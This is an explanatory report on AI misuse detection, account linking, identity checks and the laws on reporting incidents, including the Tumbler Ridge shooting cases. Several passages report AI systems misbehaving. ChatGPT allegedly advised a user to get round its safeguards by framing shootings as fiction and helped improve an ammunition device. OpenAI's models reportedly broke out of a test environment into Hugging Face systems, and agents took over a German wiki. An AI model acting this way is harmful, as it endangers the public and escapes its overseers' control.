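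To get down to 100 false alarms without a second review, the classifier would need a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent. The provider could show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low by running the classifier on about 300,000 harmless requests and getting no false alarms. The share of misuse that the classifier catches is much harder to check. If it misses one case a day, someone would have to read about 30 million unflagged requests for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Providers therefore have to measure this share on test requests that they know to be harmful, but real fraudsters may word their requests differently.

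Counting alarms by account can help. Suppose a million accounts each send ten requests a day, and the provider investigates only those with at least three alarms in a day. If false alarms were random, this rule would flag an innocent account about once every eight days. In practice, a bank employee who spends the day writing letters about bank accounts might set off three alarms. The rule would also miss a fraudster who uses each account only once.

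Appeals are one of the few public signs of how often a provider bans the wrong people. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the previous half-year. Reversals therefore rose from about three to 11 per 100 appeals. If each appeal took ten minutes to review, the more recent appeals would have kept about 61 reviewers busy every day.

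These figures don't give an error rate for bans. Some wrongly banned users never appeal, and people who open fake accounts in bulk may not either. The reasons for a ban also range from repeated misuse to opening an account in an unsupported location, according to Anthropic's help pages. An auditor could learn more by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans for each reason.

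### Requests that look innocent on their own

The classifier let the bank request through because nothing was wrong with the letter itself. A much larger deception can look just as ordinary. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, the apps used more than 4,700 invented personas to chat with at least 25,000 users. The studio's system prompt resembled that of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the scheme.

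Some requests can serve both good and bad purposes. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue could also have helped to design harmful compounds. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through because the company had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. The company concluded that it cannot reliably identify intent in such technical fields. It eventually banned the account for evading its regional restrictions, which it could establish without knowing the researcher's intent.

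Providers therefore also look for patterns across many conversations. In a set of 2025 cases, Anthropic combined classifiers, Clio (its tool for summarising use in bulk) and a method that summarises individual conversations and then summarises those summaries.

These methods still miss misuse when people divide the work between providers. The dating studio used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image-editing model for profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a propagandist who wrote articles with ChatGPT and asked it for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. If the bank fraudsters wrote their letter with one service, translated it with another and built a fake login page with a third, each provider might see too little to justify a ban.

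Providers can share what they find. Anthropic gave details of the dating apps to the other AI companies involved, and OpenAI began investigating the propagandist after a lead from Meta. But sharing can spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly labels a user a fraudster, several others may ban them too, and the user may not know where the accusation came from.

### How investigators link accounts

Investigators can compare payment cards, devices, internet addresses, sign-up dates, working hours and the wording of prompts. Each signal has its own base-rate problem. Suppose a gang runs 50 of the imaginary service's million accounts, and the provider has found one. Of the other 49, 80 per cent use the same small range of internet addresses as the known account, and so do 0.1 per cent of innocent accounts. A search of that range will find 39 more gang accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones.

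Suppose also that the gang opened 90 per cent of its accounts on the same two days, when only 1 per cent of innocent users signed up. About 35 gang accounts and ten innocent ones will then match on both signals. This calculation assumes that the two signals are unrelated among innocent users. That assumption fails for a class of 30 students who sign up together on the first day of term, because they will match on both.

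Sometimes a single detail is strong evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) notes that someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address used to register a ChatGPT account. Language and working hours are weaker evidence because people can imitate them. OpenAI considered one group of accounts "likely" to be from mainland China partly because they were mostly active during business hours there, and because their users wrote in simplified Chinese characters while claiming to represent a company in Hong Kong, where people usually use traditional ones.

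The provider also has to decide when to act. Banning one account immediately may protect the next victim, but it warns the rest of the gang. If the provider waits, it can find more accounts, but the fraud continues in the meantime. For the bank fraud, it could refuse the harmful requests straight away and leave the accounts open for a few days while it looks for others.

A ban may not keep the same people out for long. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that was a repeat offender. Providers should therefore measure both how many accounts they close and how much of the activity returns under other accounts.

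### The networks that copied Claude

The largest published cases of account linking concern distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of secretly distilling Claude, which it doesn't offer in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such request is harmless, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

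Anthropic stated "high confidence" in each attribution, based on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

In September, Anthropic published larger figures.

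| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not stated |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

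Counting requests per account would have worked much better against Alibaba than against Moonshot. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If it spread them evenly over its 5,380 accounts, each account sent fewer than six a day, as an ordinary user might.

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies bought access through the same networks. Two requests from one account, or from accounts with the same payment details, may therefore come from different companies. Investigators need evidence from the requests themselves to tell the companies apart.

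Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic hasn't published the account records. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and argues that the attacks strengthen the case for US restrictions on chip exports, which it supports. When TechInformed reported the February accusations, none of the three companies had responded publicly.

Other developers have reported similar activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to collect outputs. Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' capabilities, and disabled associated accounts. These reports make it more plausible that distillation is common, but they don't confirm Anthropic's numbers or each attribution.

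Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. This accusation is easier to test, because where a company has published its model's weights, customers could use statistical tests to compare its API with a reference model. DeepSeek allegedly selected requests from users of particular coding tools, so a general test could miss the substitution.

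### What outsiders can check in the threat reports

Influence operations, which try to sway public opinion in secret, are easier to check because their results appear in public. The propagandist who used ChatGPT and Gemini published articles as Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no trace of him in Norway's national research archive or the university library. Anyone can repeat those searches. Some Facebook pages posed as African news outlets, and until Meta removed them, readers could see that they had managers in Russia and Ukraine. Only OpenAI could show that a particular ChatGPT account was used to write the pages' posts.

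OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company considers "likely" to be Chinese. One posted complaints that data centres were raising electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs. OpenAI suspected that the first worked for a private company with government clients, but couldn't establish which institution was behind the second. The second group used some of the same images as an earlier operation, but OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection. X had independently suspended some of the accounts, which supports the claim that they were fake but not that they were Chinese. OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centres, so outside confirmation is particularly useful here.

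People whose names an operation used have also provided outside evidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that researchers listed by a think tank in one of OpenAI's cases said the affiliation was false. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that an Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but that OpenAI did not name the publications. Withholding the publications' names may spare editors who were deceived, but it makes the articles much harder for other researchers to find.

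It is harder to confirm that victims lost money to fraud than to confirm that a journalist is fake. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that "very likely" originated in Cambodia. OpenAI began investigating the network after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers' own messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this, and scammers may exaggerate to impress their bosses. Bank records and victims' complaints would be better evidence, but the provider rarely has them.

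Google has an advantage here because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates computer break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's cases as well as activity on Gemini, so Google can sometimes compare what attackers ask an AI model with what they do to their targets. Google also reported the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw.

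Phrases such as "likely" and "high confidence" are hard to audit unless the provider defines them. The provider should give separate probabilities that the accounts worked together, that they were in a particular country and that a particular organisation controlled them. An auditor could later compare these probabilities with cases that courts or other investigators had resolved. If only half of the attributions that the provider rated 90 per cent likely were correct, the auditor would know to give less weight to the provider's other attributions.

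The reports also can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable or new, not because they were typical. To learn how well the company finds ordinary fraud, an auditor needs a random sample of its decisions.

### Why an account is not a person

In September, Anthropic described criminals who used an API key stolen from a company to attack other organisations for about three weeks, so the account involved belonged to a victim. Another account turned out to belong to a reseller who relayed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

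If Anthropic's allegation about Moonshot is true, some people used Claude without knowing it. They typed their requests into what they thought was Moonshot's own model, and the requests reached Anthropic through fraudulent accounts. An investigator would be wrong to blame these users for opening the accounts.

Even the person who typed the request may not be fully responsible for it, because they may have been forced to type it. Some conversations in the Cambodian scam network mentioned detention, escape attempts and workers' debts, and OpenAI warned that people who carry out scams can themselves be victims of trafficking. If the bank email came from such a place, the police might find the person who typed the request without finding whoever was behind the scam.

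In the bank case, the provider should report its finding as "account U-7F3A requested this email" and attach the evidence about who controlled the account at 14:02. Theft of the account would be less likely if the login came from the owner's usual phone and was followed by an ordinary conversation about the owner's work, and more likely if it came from a new device in another country five minutes before the request.

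### Identity checks and tiered access

Identity checks can give investigators the name of an account holder. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users who are checked must provide a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A company called Persona holds the images, which Anthropic can view when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic can require a check when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

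Identity checks also make new accounts harder to open. In February, Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Replacing those accounts after a ban would be much harder if each one needed a different person's document and face. But criminals can steal identities, pay strangers to pass the check or take over accounts that have already passed. The provider may then give the police the name of someone who knows nothing about the fraud, and the false accusation may be more convincing because the name was verified.

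The number of honest users shut out depends on how many people the provider checks. Suppose 2 per cent of honest users fail the check because they lack a suitable document or the software makes a mistake. Checking all of the imaginary service's million accounts would shut out about 20,000 honest users. If the provider checked only the cases left after the second review, it would ask about 36,500 innocent people a year for their documents, and about 730 would fail. These checks would still be a serious burden, but far better than banning all 36,500. A fraudster with a genuine passport would pass, so the provider must also keep investigating how the account was used.

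Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a whistleblower who wants help with a complaint or a woman who wants to ask how to leave a violent husband. Once a provider can connect legal names to conversations, a court, a government or a thief may be able to do so too. Anthropic states that it uses identity data only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations, and that it may have to disclose the data if it receives a valid legal demand. TechRadar reported suspicions that the company had other purposes, which Anthropic denies. Anthropic also refuses digital identity cards and student cards, which excludes people who have no other identification.

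A check can reveal less about a user if it only has to establish one fact. For age checks on Claude, the verification company Yoti deletes the user's images and personal data and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed. This protects privacy but leaves investigators without a name. As a compromise, an outside company could keep the name and give the provider a code that stays the same whenever that person verifies a new account. The code would resemble the pseudonyms that application builders can attach to users' requests, but the outside company would still hold a valuable database of identities.

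Under tiered access, a provider vets only the users who want risky capabilities. Anyone could ask for help with an essay, but a laboratory that wanted detailed help with dangerous viruses would have to prove who it was and what it did. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. It already withholds its Mythos models from the general public. In one of the biology cases, researchers working on dangerous pathogens used some of Claude's weakest models because the safeguards on stronger ones blocked such work, which suggests that restrictions can reduce the help people get.

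A provider can verify that a laboratory exists, but not that its researchers have good intentions. The users of two accounts that worried Anthropic did research for state-supported programmes, so they might have had strong credentials. Tiers also give a private company power over who can do advanced research. A large university has lawyers and a compliance office to help with an application, while an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country may have neither. The provider should publish its criteria, explain refusals, allow appeals and report how approval rates differ between countries and types of institution.

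Tiered access would do little to prevent the bank fraud, because any useful chat service would let people write polite letters without proving their identity.

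## Reporting misuse and serious incidents

A provider that links a harmful request to an account may be the only organisation that knows about the danger. Whether it must report it depends on the kind of harm, the country and the model involved.

### The main legal duties

| Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent child sexual abuse material (US) | The CyberTipline | As soon as reasonably possible after the provider knows the facts | In force, and wider since May 2024 |
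| Threat to someone's life (US) | Nobody under general federal law, though a provider may tell the police in an emergency | None | None |
| Threat to someone's life (EU) | Police or judicial authorities, if the provider counts as a hosting service | Promptly | 17 February 2024 |
| Serious incident with a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 73) | National authority where it happened | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | On paper since 2 August 2026, in practice with the other high-risk rules |
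| Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55) | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| The same, for companies that signed the code of practice for general-purpose models | The AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025 |
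| Critical safety incident (California's SB 53) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| Critical safety incident (New York's RAISE Act) | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline and passes reports to the police. A provider must keep reported material for a year, but it does not have to search for such material. If the government forced companies to search, US courts might treat them as government agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant.

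The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's threshold is much higher. Its law covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers a death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or the developer loses control of a model. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls is covered only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's law, as amended in 2026, is similar.

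None of these duties clearly covers the bank email. In the EU, someone could argue that the teacher's loss was serious harm to property and that the model indirectly caused it, but this would matter only if the model posed systemic risk. A provider that discovers ordinary fraud can therefore often ban the account without reporting the fraud to anyone.

Even where a provider has a duty to report, it may be unclear when the reporting period starts. Suppose a classifier flags an incident on 1 March, a reviewer reads it on 8 March, and the legal team decides on 15 March that it must be reported. A 15-day deadline could fall on 16, 23 or 30 March. The provider should record all three dates so that a regulator can see how long each step took.

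### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

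OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for violating its usage policy. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. OpenAI did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

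OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it missed her second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

The letter also described a revised threshold. OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account under the new rules.

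According to the letter, OpenAI began working with experts on these criteria "several months ago", which may have been before the attack. If the new criteria were in use before the attack, a review of earlier bans could have led someone to look at the June account again. A provider that lowers its threshold should re-examine recent cases that fell just short of the old one, which it can do only if it has kept the conversations.

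The plaintiffs dispute OpenAI's explanation of the decision. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports their claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that the company's leadership rejected the review team's advice. OpenAI could have received that advice and still concluded that the case did not meet its threshold. A record of each reviewer's recommendation, the final decision, who made it and why would settle much of this dispute.

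### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. Victims and their families sued the company in California. In September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for them, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

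British Columbia filed its own suit in the federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI was negligent in not alerting the police and that the protections the company advertised were inadequate. "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy," it argues. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the government the shooter's chats.

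OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. It pointed out that the cases also concern local policing, mental health care and gun regulation. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California. In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US constitution's First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

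The company also wanted to keep the chats sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of that request on 3 December and ordered the release of court filings about the chats on 8 December. She allowed redactions of references to third parties and of practical guidance on making weapons. The parties must still negotiate over the complete logs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

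Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting the disclosure of users' communications, applies to ChatGPT. The finding could matter beyond the shooting, because the CyberTipline law uses the same definitions to determine which companies must report child sexual abuse material. If a court went further and held that ChatGPT fell outside those definitions, OpenAI's reports of this material might be voluntary.

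On 7 December, OpenAI again asked for the cases to be dismissed and accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. But refusal counts leave out the requests that ChatGPT answered. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fictional, and had suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. By 7 December, no ruling had been reported on dismissal or on where the cases should be heard.

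### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) had its first reading on 10 June, four months after the shooting. It would regulate chatbots that can simulate a sustained human relationship, if they have enough users or the government designates them as a significant risk. Sections 48 to 58 contain most of the chatbot operators' duties, but other sections set several limits.

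| Subject | What an operator would have to do | What it would not have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone | Interrupt the chat immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person (section 51) | Tell the police |
| Harmful content and behaviour | Reduce the risk that the chatbot produces harmful content or encourages violence (sections 49 and 53), and let users flag failures (section 56) | Search conversations for harmful content (section 12) |
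| Police referrals | Give a new Digital Safety Commission its criteria for referrals, if it has any, and the number and circumstances of referrals (section 58) | Have such criteria |
| Records | Keep the records needed to check its compliance (section 25) | Preserve violent content for a year, as social media services must when they block it (section 41) |

Section 17 would require the Commission to publish guidelines on when operators should notify the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This standard is lower than the one OpenAI used in June 2025, when it looked for credible and imminent planning. The guidelines would not create a duty to report, but a court might consider them when deciding whether a company had been negligent.

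The chatbot duties would probably not have changed what happened in June 2025. Section 51 depends on a user expressing an intention, and someone who presents an attack as fiction may not do so. OpenAI would have had to report only the cases it referred to the police, so its decision not to refer this account would not have appeared in its safety plan.

Too much pressure to report could also conflict with constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's legal effects, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights involved.

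### Whether providers should have a duty to warn

The case for a legal duty to report is strong where people have already read the conversations. OpenAI's reviewers had already reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account, so a duty to report it would not have required more surveillance. A company that can choose whether to report also has reasons to stay silent, since a referral may alarm users and reveal its product's conversations. A legal standard would also apply to its competitors and make it harder for managers to overrule worried reviewers.

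Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist, and that a therapist's duty concerns serious threats against an identifiable person. The comparison has another weakness, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions, while a reviewer may have only text from an account. *Tarasoff* also shows that alerting the police may not prevent violence. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and released him. Two months later, the patient killed the woman he had threatened.

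A duty to warn could produce many mistaken reports. In a hypothetical case, a provider's reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for talk of violence, and five of the users will attack someone. A strict threshold might lead to 50 referrals that include two of the five. A looser one might identify two more attackers but add 950 referrals.

At four hours each, the extra referrals would take 3,800 hours of police time a year, a modest amount for stopping two more attacks. The burden may be greater for the people whom the police visit by mistake. A visit can go badly when the person at home is psychotic or suicidal. New parents quite often have unwanted thoughts of harming their baby, and a mother who describes them to a chatbot may need reassurance or a doctor rather than a police visit.

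If users expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop talking about violent thoughts or move to another tool. Logs can't measure how many people stay silent, but they may contain signs of people leaving. According to OpenAI's December motion, Van Rootselaar complained about newer versions of ChatGPT after a series of safer replies and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. This is only one case, described by a defendant, but leaving is a plausible reaction to stricter safeguards.

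A badly designed duty could also discourage providers from looking for misuse. The lawsuits rely heavily on the fact that OpenAI flagged and reviewed the account. A company with no classifier and no reviewers would have had no such warning. If courts hold providers liable only for dangers they have noticed, a provider can reduce its liability by monitoring less, for instance by moving users to a service whose chats it can't read. Requiring every provider to look for misuse would remove that advantage, but it would mean more surveillance of innocent people.

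A narrow duty would avoid some of these problems. A provider would have to notify the police when a trained reviewer concluded that there was a credible risk of death or serious injury, even without a date or a named victim. The law would protect good-faith decisions either way, as long as the provider wrote down its reasons. The largest services would also have to employ enough reviewers, so that they couldn't avoid the duty by not reviewing anything. Providers would still make mistakes, but an auditor could find them.

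In most other cases, less drastic steps would be better. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes referrals to crisis services and alerts to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. Since July, OpenAI has also told these parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. An alert may reach someone who can help without involving the police, though it could endanger a teenager whose parent is violent.

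### What OpenAI's counts leave out

OpenAI said in a post on 30 October that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). In the first half of the year, it sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, or about 700 a day.

Child-safety reports were roughly 300 times as frequent as police referrals, but this ratio doesn't show how common child abuse and planned violence are among users, because the two are detected and reported differently. Software can recognise known abuse images by their digital fingerprints, and the law requires providers to report them once they know about them. Threats of violence usually need human judgement, and OpenAI sets its own threshold for referring them to the police.

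The CyberTipline reports contained 126,226 pieces of content. The total does not separate images that users uploaded from images that OpenAI's models generated. This distinction matters because an uploaded image is mainly evidence about a user, while a generated one also means that a safeguard failed. It is also unclear how many people the reports concern, because one person may account for dozens of reports.

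OpenAI gave no breakdown of its police referrals by country or outcome, and no figure for an earlier quarter. If the number rises from 200 to 300, the cause could be a larger share of dangerous users, more users overall, a lower threshold for referral or a better classifier. The figure also excludes cases that reviewers considered but did not refer, such as the Tumbler Ridge account, which would have appeared in such statistics in June 2025 only as a ban.

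The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. A useful report would follow cases from the first flag to the outcome. The table shows how the imaginary service might do this for six months of possible threats.

| Stage | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 40,000 |
| Read by a reviewer | 9,000 |
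| Escalated to specialists | 600 |
| Referred to the police | 30 |
| Police confirmed a danger | 4 |
| Police found no danger | 11 |
| Police did not report back | 15 |

Because some replies are missing, the number of justified referrals could be anywhere from 4 to 19 out of 30. Independent reviewers could reread all 570 escalated cases that the service did not refer and check a random sample of the 31,000 flagged accounts that nobody read. If a sample of 3,000 contained no dangerous cases, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about one in 1,000. That rate would still allow for up to about 31 dangerous accounts, about as many as the service referred.

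The report should also include the number of active users, the time from flag to decision, the results of appeals and any changes to the criteria. It should usually give numbers by country rather than by town, because a single referral in a small town could identify the person referred.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the EU's AI Office, according to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). The evaluator METR published an investigation in August, and by mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI for more information because it considered the documents the company had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends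 Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure did not settle whether the AI Act required a report. Herbosch argues that the Act required one in this case but may not cover future incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law applies at all to models that escape a test.

The main argument against a duty to report is that the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If the model was still a prototype, OpenAI could argue that neither the test nor its consequences fell under the Act. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI could reply that it never intended to test the models on another company's systems.

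However, the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from development as well as from sale and use. It would be odd to require a company to assess the risk of an escape but not to report one. The argument for a duty to report is also stronger if one of the models involved was already on the market, because the exclusion covers only work done before release.

Even if the Act applied, the harm had to be serious enough to meet its definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, and whether a compromised server counts as serious harm to property depends on the damage and on whether "property" covers data and software. If the models had exposed personal data, someone could argue that the incident breached obligations that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice supports reporting more clearly, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity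 breaches. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, but the code is voluntary and cannot change the Act's definition.

California's law probably did not require a report. The incident caused no known injuries, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The rule on deceptive models would apply only if the models had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls and shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. An AI system can therefore break into another company's computers without clearly triggering a duty to report under either European or Californian law.

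OpenAI has not applied a consistent standard in public. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that this event did not obviously meet the Act's threshold. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI revealed when the report arrived, so outsiders can't check whether it came "without undue delay". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI did not file a formal report on a separate incident known as RubyGems.

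In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. Regulators could reduce that discretion by requiring a short notice whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, even if it causes no harm. Hennis notes that the Act never mentions near misses, but the code already calls for signatories to consider them when they reassess risks. A low threshold would produce more reports, but each could be short, and companies have far fewer of these incidents to assess than conversations about violence.

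### What a useful incident report contains

A report under the code of practice should give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the model involved, the chain of events, the cause and the company's response. It should also include related patterns found through monitoring, including near misses. A company may not know all this within five days. It can send what it knows, then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", so companies have less reason to delay reporting until their lawyers have resolved every doubt.

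Different recipients need different information.

| Recipient | What to include | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Police, about a threat | The relevant messages and their times, account details, likely location, the reviewers' reasons, and a contact who answers at night | Unrelated conversations |
| AI regulator | Model and configuration versions, the sequence of events, the safeguards that failed, and the dates of any fixes | Users' names, unless the regulator needs them |
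| An organisation whose systems the model entered | Which systems it reached, what it read or changed, and how to find anything it left behind | Details of other victims |
| Public | The harm, the cause, the fix, and what is still uncertain | Instructions that would help someone repeat the incident |

A police referral is the most urgent kind of report and often the hardest to send to the right place. An account may have no street address, and an IP address can point to the wrong city. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Providers should test such contacts before they need them.

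Each report should separate facts from inferences. The other organisation can check a fact such as "The model sent 412 requests to this server between 02:10 and 02:40" against its own logs. The provider should state the evidence for an inference such as "The model was looking for the test answers". If the two organisations' logs differ, both should keep the originals until someone has explained why.

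The provider should also keep a record of the incidents it decided not to report and its reasons. A regulator that sees only the reports cannot tell whether a company that reports two incidents a year is careful or interprets "serious" narrowly.

### Limits on sharing cases between companies

Van Rootselaar's remark that she would switch to another AI model raises the question of whether OpenAI should have warned its competitors. Companies can share fingerprints of known child abuse images without sending the images, and a match means that someone has the same file. Conversations about violence have no equivalent, so one company would have to tell another that a particular person seemed dangerous. The recipient could not easily check this without seeing private chats.

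Privacy law makes it difficult for providers to share information about misuse with each other. A European provider would need a legal basis to send the information, and the recipient would need its own. If the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, its emergency exception allows a provider to give conversations to a government body but not to a competitor. Companies that agreed to refuse the same customers might also face questions under competition law.

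Sharing how an attack or fraud works is much easier to justify than sharing who is behind it. After the bank case, the imaginary service could give other companies the wording of the fraudulent letters and the addresses of the fake login pages, without customers' names. If there is a threat to life, the service should normally go to the police, who can lawfully request records from other providers. If companies exchange account details in exceptional cases, each entry should have an expiry date, a stated reason and a way for the account holder to challenge it.

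OpenAI missed the second account on its own service, even though it could compare the two accounts without anyone's permission. Better detection of returning users would probably have helped more in that case than a warning to other companies.

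## Giving auditors and regulators access

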